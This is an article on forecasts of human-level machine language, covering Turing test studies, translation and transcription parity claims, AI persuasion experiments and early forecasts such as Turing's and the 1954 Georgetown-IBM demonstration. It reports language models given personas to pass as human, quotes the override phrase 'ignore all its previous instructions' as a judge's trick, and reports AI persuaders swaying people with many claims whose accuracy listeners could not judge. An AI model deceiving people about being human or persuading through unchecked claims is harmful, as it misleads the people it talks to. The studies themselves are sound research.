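# Forecasts of human-level language in machines, and how they were revised

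## What was forecast, and how a forecast is compared with the outcome

Forecasts of human-level language are predictions of when a machine will use language about as well as an ordinary adult. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have made them since 1950, often together with predictions of when machines will match human intelligence generally. Many of the predicted dates have passed, so one can now compare the forecasts with what happened. The comparison takes some preparation because forecasters used the same words for different achievements, and many of them later changed their dates.

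### Several abilities, several dates

"Human-level language" has no single date because it covers several abilities. People converse, translate, transcribe speech and write, and many do one of these well and another badly. Each ability also needs its own test. For transcription, researchers count the words a machine gets wrong and compare that with the errors of a person who heard the same recording. For translation, they can ask bilingual readers to compare the machine's version with a professional's. Readers can also compare a machine's essay with a person's, once they agree on what makes an essay good. A conversation has no reference text, because each reply depends on what the other party has just said.

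The gap between machine and human performance can vary widely across these tests. *Speech Recognition by Machine, A Review* (2010) reported that machines made 10 to 100 times as many errors as people on most speech recognition tasks. Someone forecasting transcription at the time could track the machine error rate against the human one, but there was no comparable count for good conversation.

Researchers divided the work along similar lines. In the mid-1970s, Klinger wrote in *Recent Computer Science Research in Natural Language Processing* that much narrower goals had replaced the old goal of machine translation, and that language work now belonged to several specialised fields with different objectives. Research on speech and text stayed separate for decades, and speech researchers published outside the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on language processing. *Putting Natural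 in Natural Language Processing* (2023) found that fewer than 6% of the paper titles in the Anthology since 2010 mentioned speech or audio.

*Is spoken language all-or-nothing?* (2016) describes how Apple's talking assistant Siri, released in 2011, combined speech recognition, speech synthesis, language processing and dialogue management. A machine built this way cannot reach human-level spoken conversation until all four parts have reached human level.

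### The Turing test

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of machine conversation. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, calls it a defining inspiration of early AI research. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a game for three people. An interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman, whom he knows only as X and Y. The man tries to mislead him about which is which, and the woman tries to help him. Their answers are typed so that their voices don't reveal who is answering. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the version most people now have in mind, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the interrogator questions a machine and a person and has to say which is the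 machine.

Turing wanted to separate intellectual capacities from physical ones, so nobody in the game sees or hears anybody else. Passing is therefore no evidence that a machine can transcribe speech. The game also doesn't reward ability as such. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, gets the answer 105621, which is wrong by 100. A person might well make that mistake, and a machine that answered correctly in an instant would give itself away. Turing granted that this put the machine at a disadvantage. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) cites critics who go further and call the game a test of humanness rather than intelligence.

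The bigger difficulty for a forecaster is that the test has no fixed settings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the interrogator's permitted success rate, the length of the session and the number of exchanges can all be adjusted. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) finds several variants in Turing's 1950 paper alone, and Shieber quotes a 1952 BBC broadcast in which Turing described another, with a jury that judges many times. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) concludes that there is no single Turing test, only Turing-like tests.

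The choice of judge matters as much as the rules. Rapaport contrasts an ordinary person having a friendly chat with an AI expert who probes for weaknesses. A machine that passes with the first judge could fail with the second. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford raised this as an objection to the whole procedure in 1995. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) summarises their argument that a pass may show either that the machine was intelligent or only that the interrogator failed to ask informative questions.

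A program is more likely to pass by luck when the trial is small. If the pass mark is fooling 30% of interrogators, a program that fools 15% in the long run has about an 18% chance of passing with ten interrogators, but well under a one in a thousand chance with a hundred. So the forecast "a machine will pass the Turing test by 2030" is too vague to check properly without the choice of judges, the length of the conversations, the pass mark and the number of trials.

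### Why fluent language looked like proof of intelligence

Human-level general intelligence is the ability to do most or all intellectual work about as well as people, including work that involves little talk. A machine could in principle converse like an adult and still be very bad at planning a week's work. Early forecasters still often took human-level language as proof of general intelligence, for plausible reasons.

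One reason for using conversation as the test is much older than computers. Daniel Dennett, in his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* by Epstein, Roberts and Beber (2008), traces it to René Descartes, who thought in the 17th century that sensible conversation was the sure way to tell a man from a machine. Turing added that questions and answers can cover almost any field of human endeavour, and his own examples range from a sonnet to a chess problem. If an interrogator may ask about anything and the machine answers well on every subject, it is hard to say what general ability it could still lack.

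Programmers used the term *AI-complete* for problems whose solution presupposes human-level intelligence. The term's 1993 entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of their slang, gives as an example a system that can understand and speak a language as well as a human. According to the entry, every attempt so far had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" that the problem seemed to need. Alex_Altair and Costanza R, in *AI-Complete*, give the usual explanation, that understanding arbitrary language seems to require broad general knowledge. For example, to translate "The jug would not go in the cupboard because it was too tall" into French, where jugs are feminine and cupboards masculine, a translator has to know which of them was too tall, and cannot work this out from grammar alone. If all of language is like this, human-level language cannot arrive before human-level general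 intelligence, and forecasters can use the same date for both.

Habit also played a part, because until recently every fluent speaker anyone had met was a person. In *Parsing the Turing Test*, Robert Epstein, who later helped to turn the Turing test into an annual contest, recalls typing to ELIZA, a simple conversation program of the 1960s. He writes that at the time he would have guessed that truly intelligent machines were "just around the corner", and that he was wrong.

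*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) calls it a fallacy to infer good thinking from good language. The paper distinguishes formal competence, which is getting the form of a language right, from functional competence, which is using language to get things done in the world. Someone who writes "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" rather than "is asleep" shows formal competence. Persuading the dogs' owner to take them home requires functional competence and some knowledge of the owner.

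Brain scans show that the regions which respond when people read, hear or produce sentences do not respond when they do arithmetic or logic. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and reason about cause and effect. This is good evidence that thought can survive without language. The forecasters, however, assumed that fluent language cannot occur without thought, and the evidence from aphasia hardly bears on that. Language models, programs that learn from text to predict the next word, provide better evidence against the assumption. Mahowald and colleagues judged in 2024 that these models were near human level in the rules and patterns of English but inconsistent in using it.

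*The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to expect such a gap. If a machine built to track rats across a city happened to pass the test, that would be impressive. But because the test is well known, the first machines to pass will be ones built to pass it, and they may be good at little else. Readers replied that an interrogator can ask about anything, including things no designer prepared for, and that a machine could not answer such questions well without being intelligent. This reply is strong for a long session with a determined judge but weak for five minutes of friendly chat, and passing the short version doesn't show when general intelligence will arrive.

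### The parts of a usable forecast

A forecast that others can check includes an event, a date, a probability and any condition the forecaster attaches. "Just around the corner" has no date, so there was never a set time to check it. Epstein could call it wrong only because nearly four decades had passed.

A forecast has to define the event, including the test and its settings. The date needs a probability because "by 2040" can mean that the event is as likely as not by then, or that it is nearly certain. One person can give a 50 per cent chance for 2040 and a 90 per cent chance for 2075. If someone with the same view reported only the 2075 date, the two would appear to disagree. Other percentages in a forecast can easily be mistaken for this probability. The 70 per cent in Turing's forecast is the highest chance the interrogator may have of making the right identification, and Turing gave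 no probability that the forecast would come true.

A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance may have been right about the odds even if the event doesn't happen. Her odds can only be checked across many forecasts. If they are accurate, about seven in ten of the events she put at 70% should occur.

The conditions attached to a forecast are typically about resources, such as a level of funding or an amount of computer memory. If a condition isn't met, the forecast is neither right nor wrong. Forecasters can use this to excuse a missed date, because in hindsight almost any missed forecast can seem to have depended on money that never came. A fair comparison counts only the conditions that the forecaster stated at the time.

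### Lead time and the revision rate

Write t for the year in which someone makes a forecast and m for the date it names. The lead time is m - t, the number of years the forecaster expects to wait. When the same person or group answers the same question again later, the revision rate measures how fast the date has moved:

r = (m2 - m1) / (t2 - t1)

Here m1 is the date named in year t1, and m2 the date named in year t2.

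Suppose a forecaster says in 2000 that machines will hold adult conversations by 2020, and in 2010 says 2025 instead. (The example is invented.) The date has moved by 5 years while 10 years went by, so r = 5/10 = 0.5. The lead time was 20 years and is now 15. In general the lead time changes by (r - 1) × (t2 - t1), which here is -0.5 × 10 = -5 years. Other answers in 2010 would have given other rates:

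| Date named in 2010 | r | Lead time in 2010 | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 1.5 | 25 years | The event recedes faster than time passes |
| 2030 | 1 | 20 years | The event stays equally far off |
| 2025 | 0.5 | 15 years | The date slips, but the event comes closer |
| 2020 | 0 | 10 years | The forecaster keeps the original date |
| 2015 | -0.5 | 5 years | The date moves earlier |

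When the rate is above 1, the wait grows longer. When it is between 0 and 1, the wait shortens by less than a year for each year that passes, and when it is below 0, the wait shortens by more than a year. If the invented forecaster's date keeps slipping by half a year per year, her 15 remaining years will take 30 to run out, and her forecast date will not arrive until 2040, instead of the 2025 she now names. The rate may change, however.

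Slippage is not always a sign of bad forecasting, because a year that passes without the event is evidence that can justify a later date. Suppose an event that hasn't happened yet always has a 3.4% chance of happening in the next year. The date by which it is as likely as not to happen is then always about 20 years away. A forecaster who knew the odds exactly would move her date one year later every year (r = 1), and she would be right every time.

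The rate r also misleads when the two forecasts answer different questions. If the first gives an even-odds date and the second a near-certain one, or if the wording of the event changed in between, r measures the change of question. Short gaps between forecasts exaggerate the rate. People like round numbers, so a move from 2040 to 2045 within one year, which gives r = 5, may reflect little more than rounding.

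### Rules, statistics and neural networks

What forecasters expected to happen during the lead time depended on how they thought a machine would acquire language. Engineers have tried three approaches. They wrote explicit rules for grammar and facts about the world by hand. They also gathered statistics on which words follow which, an approach that goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the mid-20th century. A program that uses only the previous two words has no basis for choosing "are" over "is" in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", because "my bedroom" doesn't show that the subject is plural. Finally, they trained neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers, on large collections of text. As Mahowald and colleagues describe the procedure, the network predicts the next word or piece of a word, compares its prediction with the actual text, and adjusts its numbers to reduce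 the error. A forecaster who expects engineers to write rules can try to count the rules still missing, while one who expects them to train a network has to estimate how much text and computing it will need.

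## When machines reached the abilities that had been forecast

Machines matched people at some language tasks years earlier than at others, and researchers still disagree about many of the dates. Usually, someone reports that a system has equalled people, then critics repeat the comparison under stricter conditions and find that people still do better. Stricter tests therefore give later dates, or none so far.

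### What Turing predicted for the year 2000

Turing's 1950 paper contains both a criterion and a forecast, which later writers have often confused. The criterion is that interrogators go wrong as often as they do in the man-woman game, and Turing gave no date for meeting it. He forecast a weaker achievement for about the year 2000, when an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. A machine could therefore meet the forecast by fooling 30% of interrogators, fewer than the half who would be wrong if they guessed at random. *Who are you?* (2026) makes the same distinction between the forecast and the criterion.

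This mix-up lay behind the best-known early claim that a machine had passed the Turing test. At an event at the Royal Society in London in June 2014, Professor Kevin Warwick announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. Moore, a speech researcher, records the resulting furore in his timeline of the field, *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) object in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that the organisers had mistaken Turing's forecast for his pass mark. The programmers had also given the chatbot the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more forgiving of its poor answers.

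Language models reached Turing's figure in 2023. That year, about 1.5 million people played Human or Not?, an online game in which they chatted for two minutes at a time with a stranger or a chatbot. According to Temtsin and colleagues, players recognised the chatbots 60% of the time, well under Turing's 70%. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), some versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 also met the figure by passing as human at least 30% of the time. In both cases the interrogator talked to one partner and judged whether it was a human or a machine, which is easier for the machine than Turing's three-player game. Machines reached the figure in a controlled three-player game in 2025. Turing had made his forecast 50 years ahead, and machines met it 23 to 25 years late.

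### Five minutes and fifteen minutes of conversation

The best evidence that people can no longer pick out the machine comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants for studies. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then chose which was the person. The machines waited a little before each reply, and longer when the messages were longer. Jones and Bergen first released their results from the five-minute games in 2025.

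Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, played under two sets of instructions. The short set explained that this was a Turing test, told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and added some background such as recent news. The long set also gave the model a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With the persona, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games and LLaMa in 56%. With the short instructions, the rates were 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa, high enough to meet Turing's forecast but below the 50% expected from guessing.

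Jones and Bergen also entered ELIZA, the simple program from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators could spot a weak machine. The interrogators did so 77% of the time. Among the Prolific participants, though, ELIZA won 20 of 73 games, two short of passing Turing's 30% mark. This makes the mark look very low, but newer chatbots may have helped ELIZA win some of its games. Some interrogators took it for a person because they thought an AI system would not be so rude, and an interrogator in 2000 would have had no polite chatbots to compare it with.

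The three-player design makes the judge choose between a person and a machine. This removes a weakness of the one-to-one version, in which a judge who calls everybody human will pass any machine. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) used the one-to-one version, with participants talking for five minutes to either a person or a machine. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, but judged real people to be human more often.

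Temtsin and colleagues criticise the use of a persona, comparing it with the Goostman trick. The instructions in the one-to-one study described GPT-4 as young, a bit sassy and bad at maths, so interrogators may have expected little of it. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs some instructions, and that seeming plausible isn't enough to win the three-player game, because the machine has to seem more human than the real person next to it. They also concede that the human players might have done just as well as GPT-4.5 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old. The persona matters less for dating the ability than the critics suggest, because forecasters wanted to know whether a machine could converse like a person, and the instructions are part of the machine. But GPT-4.5's win rate fell from 73% to 36% without the persona, which shows that it needed instructions on how to seem human.

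Half the conversations in the first tests, which lasted five minutes, had eight messages or fewer, so Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games with 205 new Prolific participants. These games all lasted the full 15 minutes, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. Interrogators picked the real person in 41% of games against GPT-5 and 44% against LLaMa, both with the persona, and in 83% against ELIZA. LLaMa's win rate with Prolific participants fell from 65% in the five-minute games to 56%. The extra time may have helped interrogators a little, but they still did no better than guessing against GPT-5 or LLaMa.

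These interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so a determined questioner might do better. The interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick, such as telling the machine to ignore all its previous instructions. Witnesses who didn't know something that any AI system would know were usually human, and this was one of the better ways to tell.

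Participants who said they knew a lot about language models did no better than the rest. But Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts, and they list tests with experts and tests lasting an hour or more as future work. It is unclear whether Turing would have wanted expert interrogators. Temtsin and colleagues quote his 1952 remark that the interrogator "should not be expert" about machines, and they excluded students of computer science and philosophy from their own computer game for that reason.

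### The test that GPT-4-Turbo failed

Temtsin and colleagues, who ran their games at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, say they followed Turing's 1950 paper more closely than anyone before them. They set no time limit, and they also ran Turing's original man-woman game to find out how often interrogators get it wrong. Interrogators were right in 16 of the 37 man-woman games (43%), which is no better than guessing, and in 36 of the 37 computer games.

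GPT-4-Turbo clearly failed, and Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims of a pass are premature. They suspect that short time limits helped the machines in other studies, since their own interrogators took about 14 minutes on average to identify the computer. Their data offer little support for this, because they found no significant link between the length of a game and the interrogator's success. However, with only one error in 37 computer games, a link would have been hard to detect. The 15-minute games with GPT-5 are stronger evidence against the time limit as the cause.

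The choice of model and its instructions explain the gap better, so both teams can be right about the models they tested. GPT-4-Turbo is older than any of the models that passed the three-player test. Its instructions were to answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences, and to make frequent grammatical mistakes, which is an unusual way for a student to chat. Jones and Bergen got a similar result with GPT-4o, a related model, which won 21% of its games without a persona, about the same share as ELIZA. They also cite earlier three-player tests in which interrogators identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

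The man-woman game gives a rough way to apply Turing's actual criterion to the newer models. If interrogators are right 43% of the time when a man imitates a woman, GPT-4.5 passes easily, since they were right only 27% of the time against it, and GPT-5 and LLaMa in the longer games do about as well as the men. The comparison is loose, because the players came from different countries and Temtsin and colleagues had only 37 man-woman games. A proper check would have the same pool of players play both games, with a recent model as the machine.

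Temtsin and colleagues note that in 1952 Turing said it would take "at least 100 years" for a machine to pass his test. A pass in 2025 came 27 years before the earliest date implied by that forecast.

### Finnish conversation and spoken conversation

Nearly all of this evidence is in English, the language with the most text for a model to learn from. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, preregistered the prediction that a model would do worse in Finnish. Much less Finnish text exists, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the formal Finnish that people publish. In an earlier imitation game, even Somali immigrants' children who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

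ChatGPT 5.2 played 36 games in May 2026. Instead of receiving a prewritten persona, it wrote its own instructions from the description of the experiment given to the human players. The only added instruction was that its answers should be about as long as the human's. The judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, with three undecided, so the model passed.

Judges who relied on style did worst. Many of them took slang and colloquial word forms as signs of a person, and judges were wrong more often than right in the rounds where they went by language. Questions about memories and feelings, and about what language models can and can't do, worked better.

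The result is weaker than it looks. With only 36 games, the figures are still compatible with judges being right nearly two times in three. A machine passes if its judges do not do significantly better than chance, which is easier to achieve when there are few games. The judges also asked only about five questions each on average, even though the games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Players were judging one conversation and answering questions in another, so they spent much of that time on things other than judging.

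The model's success in Finnish makes it less likely that fluent conversation is confined to English, but it is weak evidence about languages with hardly any written text. Segersven and Henttonen call Finnish a low-resource language, but it has newspapers and a literature, and is spoken in a highly digitalised society. Most of the world's languages have far fewer such resources.

Some gaps concern experience more than language. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but was unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training.

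People can still often tell a machine from a human in spoken conversation. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a Turing test on spoken dialogues, which human judges classified correctly 73% of the time. Nine AI models averaged 45% on the same task, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63%.

The text results come from games of different lengths and with different models:

| Test | Machine | Length of game | Judge picked the real person |
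|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with persona | up to 5 minutes | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5, short instructions | up to 5 minutes | 64% |
| Jones and Bergen | ELIZA | up to 5 minutes | 77% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 41% |
| Jones and Bergen | LLaMa with persona | 15 minutes | 44% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | no limit, 14 minutes on average | 97% |
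| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2, in Finnish | no limit, 30 to 100 minutes | 47%, with 8% undecided |

### Translation

Researchers claimed parity with human translators well before any language model passed a controlled Turing test. Forecasters in 1954 had expected useful machine translation within a few years. In March 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. Bilingual raters scored the translations one sentence at a time, and the machine's scores did not differ significantly from the professionals'.

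Later that year Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk had professional translators compare the machine's translations with human ones, both as single sentences and as whole articles. When the translators saw whole articles, they preferred the human versions. Some mistakes are visible only across sentences. For example, a system that translates each sentence separately may spell a person's name in two ways, and a rater who sees only one of the sentences can't notice.

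Antonio Toral and colleagues objected instead that some of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, so these sentences were easier for the machine to translate than ordinary Chinese news would have been.

Microsoft's claim of parity holds up for isolated news sentences, translated in one direction between two languages with a great deal of available text. The translators preferred human translations of whole articles, which puts parity for those later than 2018.

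### Transcription

Claims that machines could transcribe speech as well as people came only a few years after the 2010 review found machines far behind people on most tasks. According to Moore's timeline, the Chinese company Baidu said in December 2015 that its speech recognition was competitive with humans in some settings. In October 2016, Microsoft reported that its system got about 5.9% of the words wrong in a set of recorded telephone conversations, roughly the same error rate as professional transcribers it had tested on the same recordings.

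IBM researchers then ran their own test of human transcribers and found an error rate of 5.1%. By that standard, Microsoft's 2016 system had fallen short. In August 2017 Xuedong Huang, the company's chief speech scientist, again announced parity, with a system that had reached 5.1%. Human transcribers make fewer mistakes when they take more care, so a claim of parity depends on which transcribers the researchers hired and how much time those transcribers had.

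The date of parity also depends on the recordings. Each speaker on these telephone calls had a separate line, so the machine never had to distinguish between several voices in one room. The Microsoft results therefore establish the date only for clear telephone speech, not for noisy rooms, strong accents or people who talk over one another. Huang, who had forecast parity in January 2016, said at the time that understanding speech was "a different story".

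### Persuasion

A persuader has to change the listener's opinion, not just sound human. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, cite earlier work in which AI systems could not match professional debaters. In their own experiments, first published in June 2026, they gave the human side every advantage they could think of.

In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something neutral. Compared with that group, members of the public shifted ratings by 4.7 points. The researchers also held a tournament among 1,154 people and invited back the best performers, who shifted ratings by 7.2 points. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted ratings by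 8.3 points. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems shifted ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Across the first two experiments, the researchers estimated an effect for each of 275 human persuaders, and none was above the AI average.

Much of this advantage comes from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words in less than a second. In a second experiment, the researchers made an AI system write short messages at human speed. They also coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coached debaters tied with the slowed-down system.

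The tie is the more useful result for judging human-level language, because typing speed is not a language skill. Even when slowed down, the system matched some of the best debaters in the world. The coached debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points, about twice as far as members of the public had in the first experiment, so the slowed-down system was well above the level of an ordinary adult.

However, the AI systems' success at persuasion doesn't show that they argued well. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved. The accuracy of the claims mattered much less, and listeners were almost completely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

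Hackenburg and colleagues then tested behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children after talking with an AI system or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, talking with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking with the AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

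Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

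All the conversations, including those with canvassers, were typed exchanges between strangers, with people who had signed up for paid studies. A machine that wins under these conditions might not win on a doorstep, or against someone the listener already trusts.

### The dates for each ability

The early dates below come from the most lenient serious test of each ability, and the late dates come from stricter tests. The table lists a late date as open if nobody has yet shown that machines pass the stricter test.

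| Ability | Criterion | Earliest defensible date | Latest defensible date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text conversation, by Turing's forecast | Interrogators are right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes | 2023, in one-to-one chats | 2025, in the three-player game |
| Text conversation, indistinguishable from a person | Lay interrogators do no better than guessing | 2024, in one-to-one chats with GPT-4 | 2026, in 15-minute three-player games; open for expert interrogators and for sessions of an hour or more |
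| Spoken conversation | Judges cannot tell the machine from a person | Not reached in the 2026 speech test | Open |
| Translation | Raters score the machine as highly as a professional translator | 2018, for single sentences of Chinese news | Later than 2018 for whole articles; open for languages with little text |
| Transcription | The machine gets no more words wrong than professional transcribers | 2016, for clear telephone speech | Open for noisy rooms, strong accents and overlapping voices |
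| Persuasion | The machine changes opinions at least as much as skilled people do | Late 2025, when the text experiments began | 2026, when the results came out; open for speech and for people who know each other |

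## Forecasts from counting the work left to do

The oldest way of dating human-level language treats it as a construction job. A forecaster estimates how many rules, instructions or facts a complete system needs, subtracts those that programmers have already written, and divides the remainder by the number they add each year. Write T for the total, E for the number that exist and v for the number added per year. The job will then take

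(T - E) / v years.

If a translation program needs 10,000 rules, has 2,000 and gains 1,000 a year, its makers will finish in eight years. (These figures are invented.) The makers can check their own records for the number of rules they have written and the number they add each year. They can only guess the total needed, because nobody has yet built a complete system whose rules they could count.

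The guess does more damage if the total grows during the work. Suppose that the programmers discover each year that they need another 500 rules. The gap then closes by only 500 a year, and the job takes 16 years instead of eight. After one year, with 3,000 rules written and 10,500 needed, a forecaster who repeats the sum will find 7.5 years left, so her date has slipped by half a year. In general, if the total grows by g per year and she always treats the latest total as final, her revision rate is

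r = g / v.

When programmers discover new requirements as fast as they meet old ones, r is 1 and the end stays equally far off.

### Turing's sixty programmers

Turing (1950) expected that by about the year 2000 a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (ones and zeros) could reach his 70% mark in five-minute games. That was roughly 6,000 times the capacity of the computer then working at Manchester, which stored about 165,000.

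Turing started from estimates of the brain's storage capacity, which ranged from 10 billion binary digits to a million billion. He preferred the low end, and he believed that people use only a very small fraction of it for the higher kinds of thinking and most of it for remembering what they have seen. Since a player in the imitation game doesn't need to see, he said he would be surprised if the game required more than a billion digits, "at any rate against a blind man". For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at two billion.

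Turing expected the main obstacle to be programming rather than hardware. Engineers could already build a store of ten million digits, and parts of existing computers worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, so he thought the machines probably didn't need to get any faster. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and reckoned that about sixty workers might finish the programming in fifty years "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket".

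He didn't print the sum, but it is easy to reconstruct:

1,000 digits × 60 workers × 365 days × 50 years = 1,095,000,000 digits

The sixty workers would write about 1.1 billion digits if they took no days off, just enough to fill the billion-digit store. At 250 working days a year, they would write only 750 million digits in the same time, and Turing would have needed eighty workers.

The calculation assumes that people have to write every digit in the store, which may be too pessimistic, since a program also needs empty space to work in. It also assumes that they never discard any of their work, which is far too optimistic.

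Turing assumed the fifty years and calculated how many people he would need, so the date is not a result of the calculation. The job comes to about 3,000 years of one person's work, which 600 programmers could have finished by 1955, while six would have needed until 2450. The calculation does show that the task was not absurdly large for a government or a big company. Turing acknowledged that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and wrote that the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

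### The hundred years of 1952

In a BBC discussion of January 1952, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with, as the mathematician Max Newman put it, "no questions barred". The other speakers were the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot describes the script in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

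Turing probably had different events in mind in 1950 and 1952. His 1950 date of about 2000 was only for fooling three interrogators in ten, while in 1952 he and Newman were discussing success under unrestricted questioning, which he put at 2052 or later. If both dates were for the same event, he changed his forecast by about 52 years or more in two years, a revision rate of at least 26, which would be extraordinary. Proudfoot calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the start of this century. She is right about the full test, but he did expect the weaker result by then.

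There is some evidence on the other side. The 1950 game doesn't bar any questions either, so Newman's phrase alone cannot separate the two events. Turing may also have become more careful. Archibald Clow, a BBC producer who met him in 1950, suspected that a hostile reaction to the paper had made him "excessively cautious". Turing's view of computing speed also seems to have changed. In 1950 he had thought existing speeds were probably enough. In the broadcast, when Newman remarked that a computer might need thousands of millions of years to work through every variation of a chess game, Turing replied that all the real technical difficulty would lie in this "time factor".

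He may have become more pessimistic about the difficult version of the test while keeping his date for the easy one. Nobody can tell from these two statements how far he revised either date, because he never gave two dates for the same event.

### The demonstration of January 1954

Turing never hired the sixty programmers he proposed. People began writing rules for language in earnest with machine translation, which became famous on 7 January 1954, when IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating Russian sentences into English at IBM's New York headquarters. In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, John Hutchins, a historian of the field, writes that coverage of the event was probably the most influential publicity machine translation has ever received.

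Leon Dostert led the Georgetown side. He had been Eisenhower's interpreter during the war and had set up the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials. The linguist Paul Garvin worked out the rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them.

The program had a dictionary of 250 entries, made up of whole words, stems and endings. Each entry had one or two English equivalents and some code numbers. Six rules used the codes to decide which equivalent to print and in what order. For example, the entry for the stem *ugl-* gave both "coal" and "angle", and its code made the computer check the ending that followed. If the ending was *-ya*, the computer printed "coal", and if it was *-a*, it printed "angle". Another rule changed the word order. Russian has "general major" where English has "major general", so a code on the second word made the computer check the first for a matching code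 and, if it found one, print the two in reverse. The sixth rule told the computer to print the first equivalent and keep the original order. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes all six rules.

Before the demonstration, the linguists tested the rules by giving the sentences and instructions to officials in Washington who knew no Russian. The officials translated the sentences correctly, which confirmed that the instructions were complete for those sentences.

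Dostert and Garvin had picked the sentences to suit the rules. Most of the sixty or so came from organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They produce starch out of potatoes", "Starch is produced out of potatoes" and "They produce alcohol out of potatoes". Garvin entered verb forms like "is produced" whole, so the program never had to interpret verb endings. The sentences contained no negatives, questions or second clauses, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Between a dozen and twenty sentences dealt with other subjects. Journalists preferred these, and many printed "We transmit thoughts by means of speech".

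Other researchers suspected a trick. Members of the Georgetown group replied that the program really ran and followed its rules to produce the translations. Hutchins accepts this for the chemistry sentences, where adding nouns to the dictionary would have let the program translate more sentences of the same patterns. But the team had written the entries and codes for the general sentences specifically to fit those sentences, so translating them was no evidence that the program could translate any others.

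### "Five, perhaps three years"

At the demonstration, Dostert predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" the conversion of meaning by machine "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". He also warned that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. *Electronic Translation* (1954), an article in the *Journal of the Franklin Institute* that mostly repeats IBM's press release, records both the forecast and the warning. Dostert expected engineers to start with separate dictionaries for technical fields, where a word usually has one likely meaning, and to reach everyday language later.

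This was far short of predicting that machines would translate as well as people, but some newspapers left out this limit. *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954* (Hutchins, 1994) reprints a *Christian Science Monitor* article in which IBM and Georgetown expected machines to be "translating all languages with equal aplomb and dispatch" within a few years. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM told the *New York Times* that a computer designed for translation should be ready in three to five years, and the Georgetown scholars believed they could finish their part by then.

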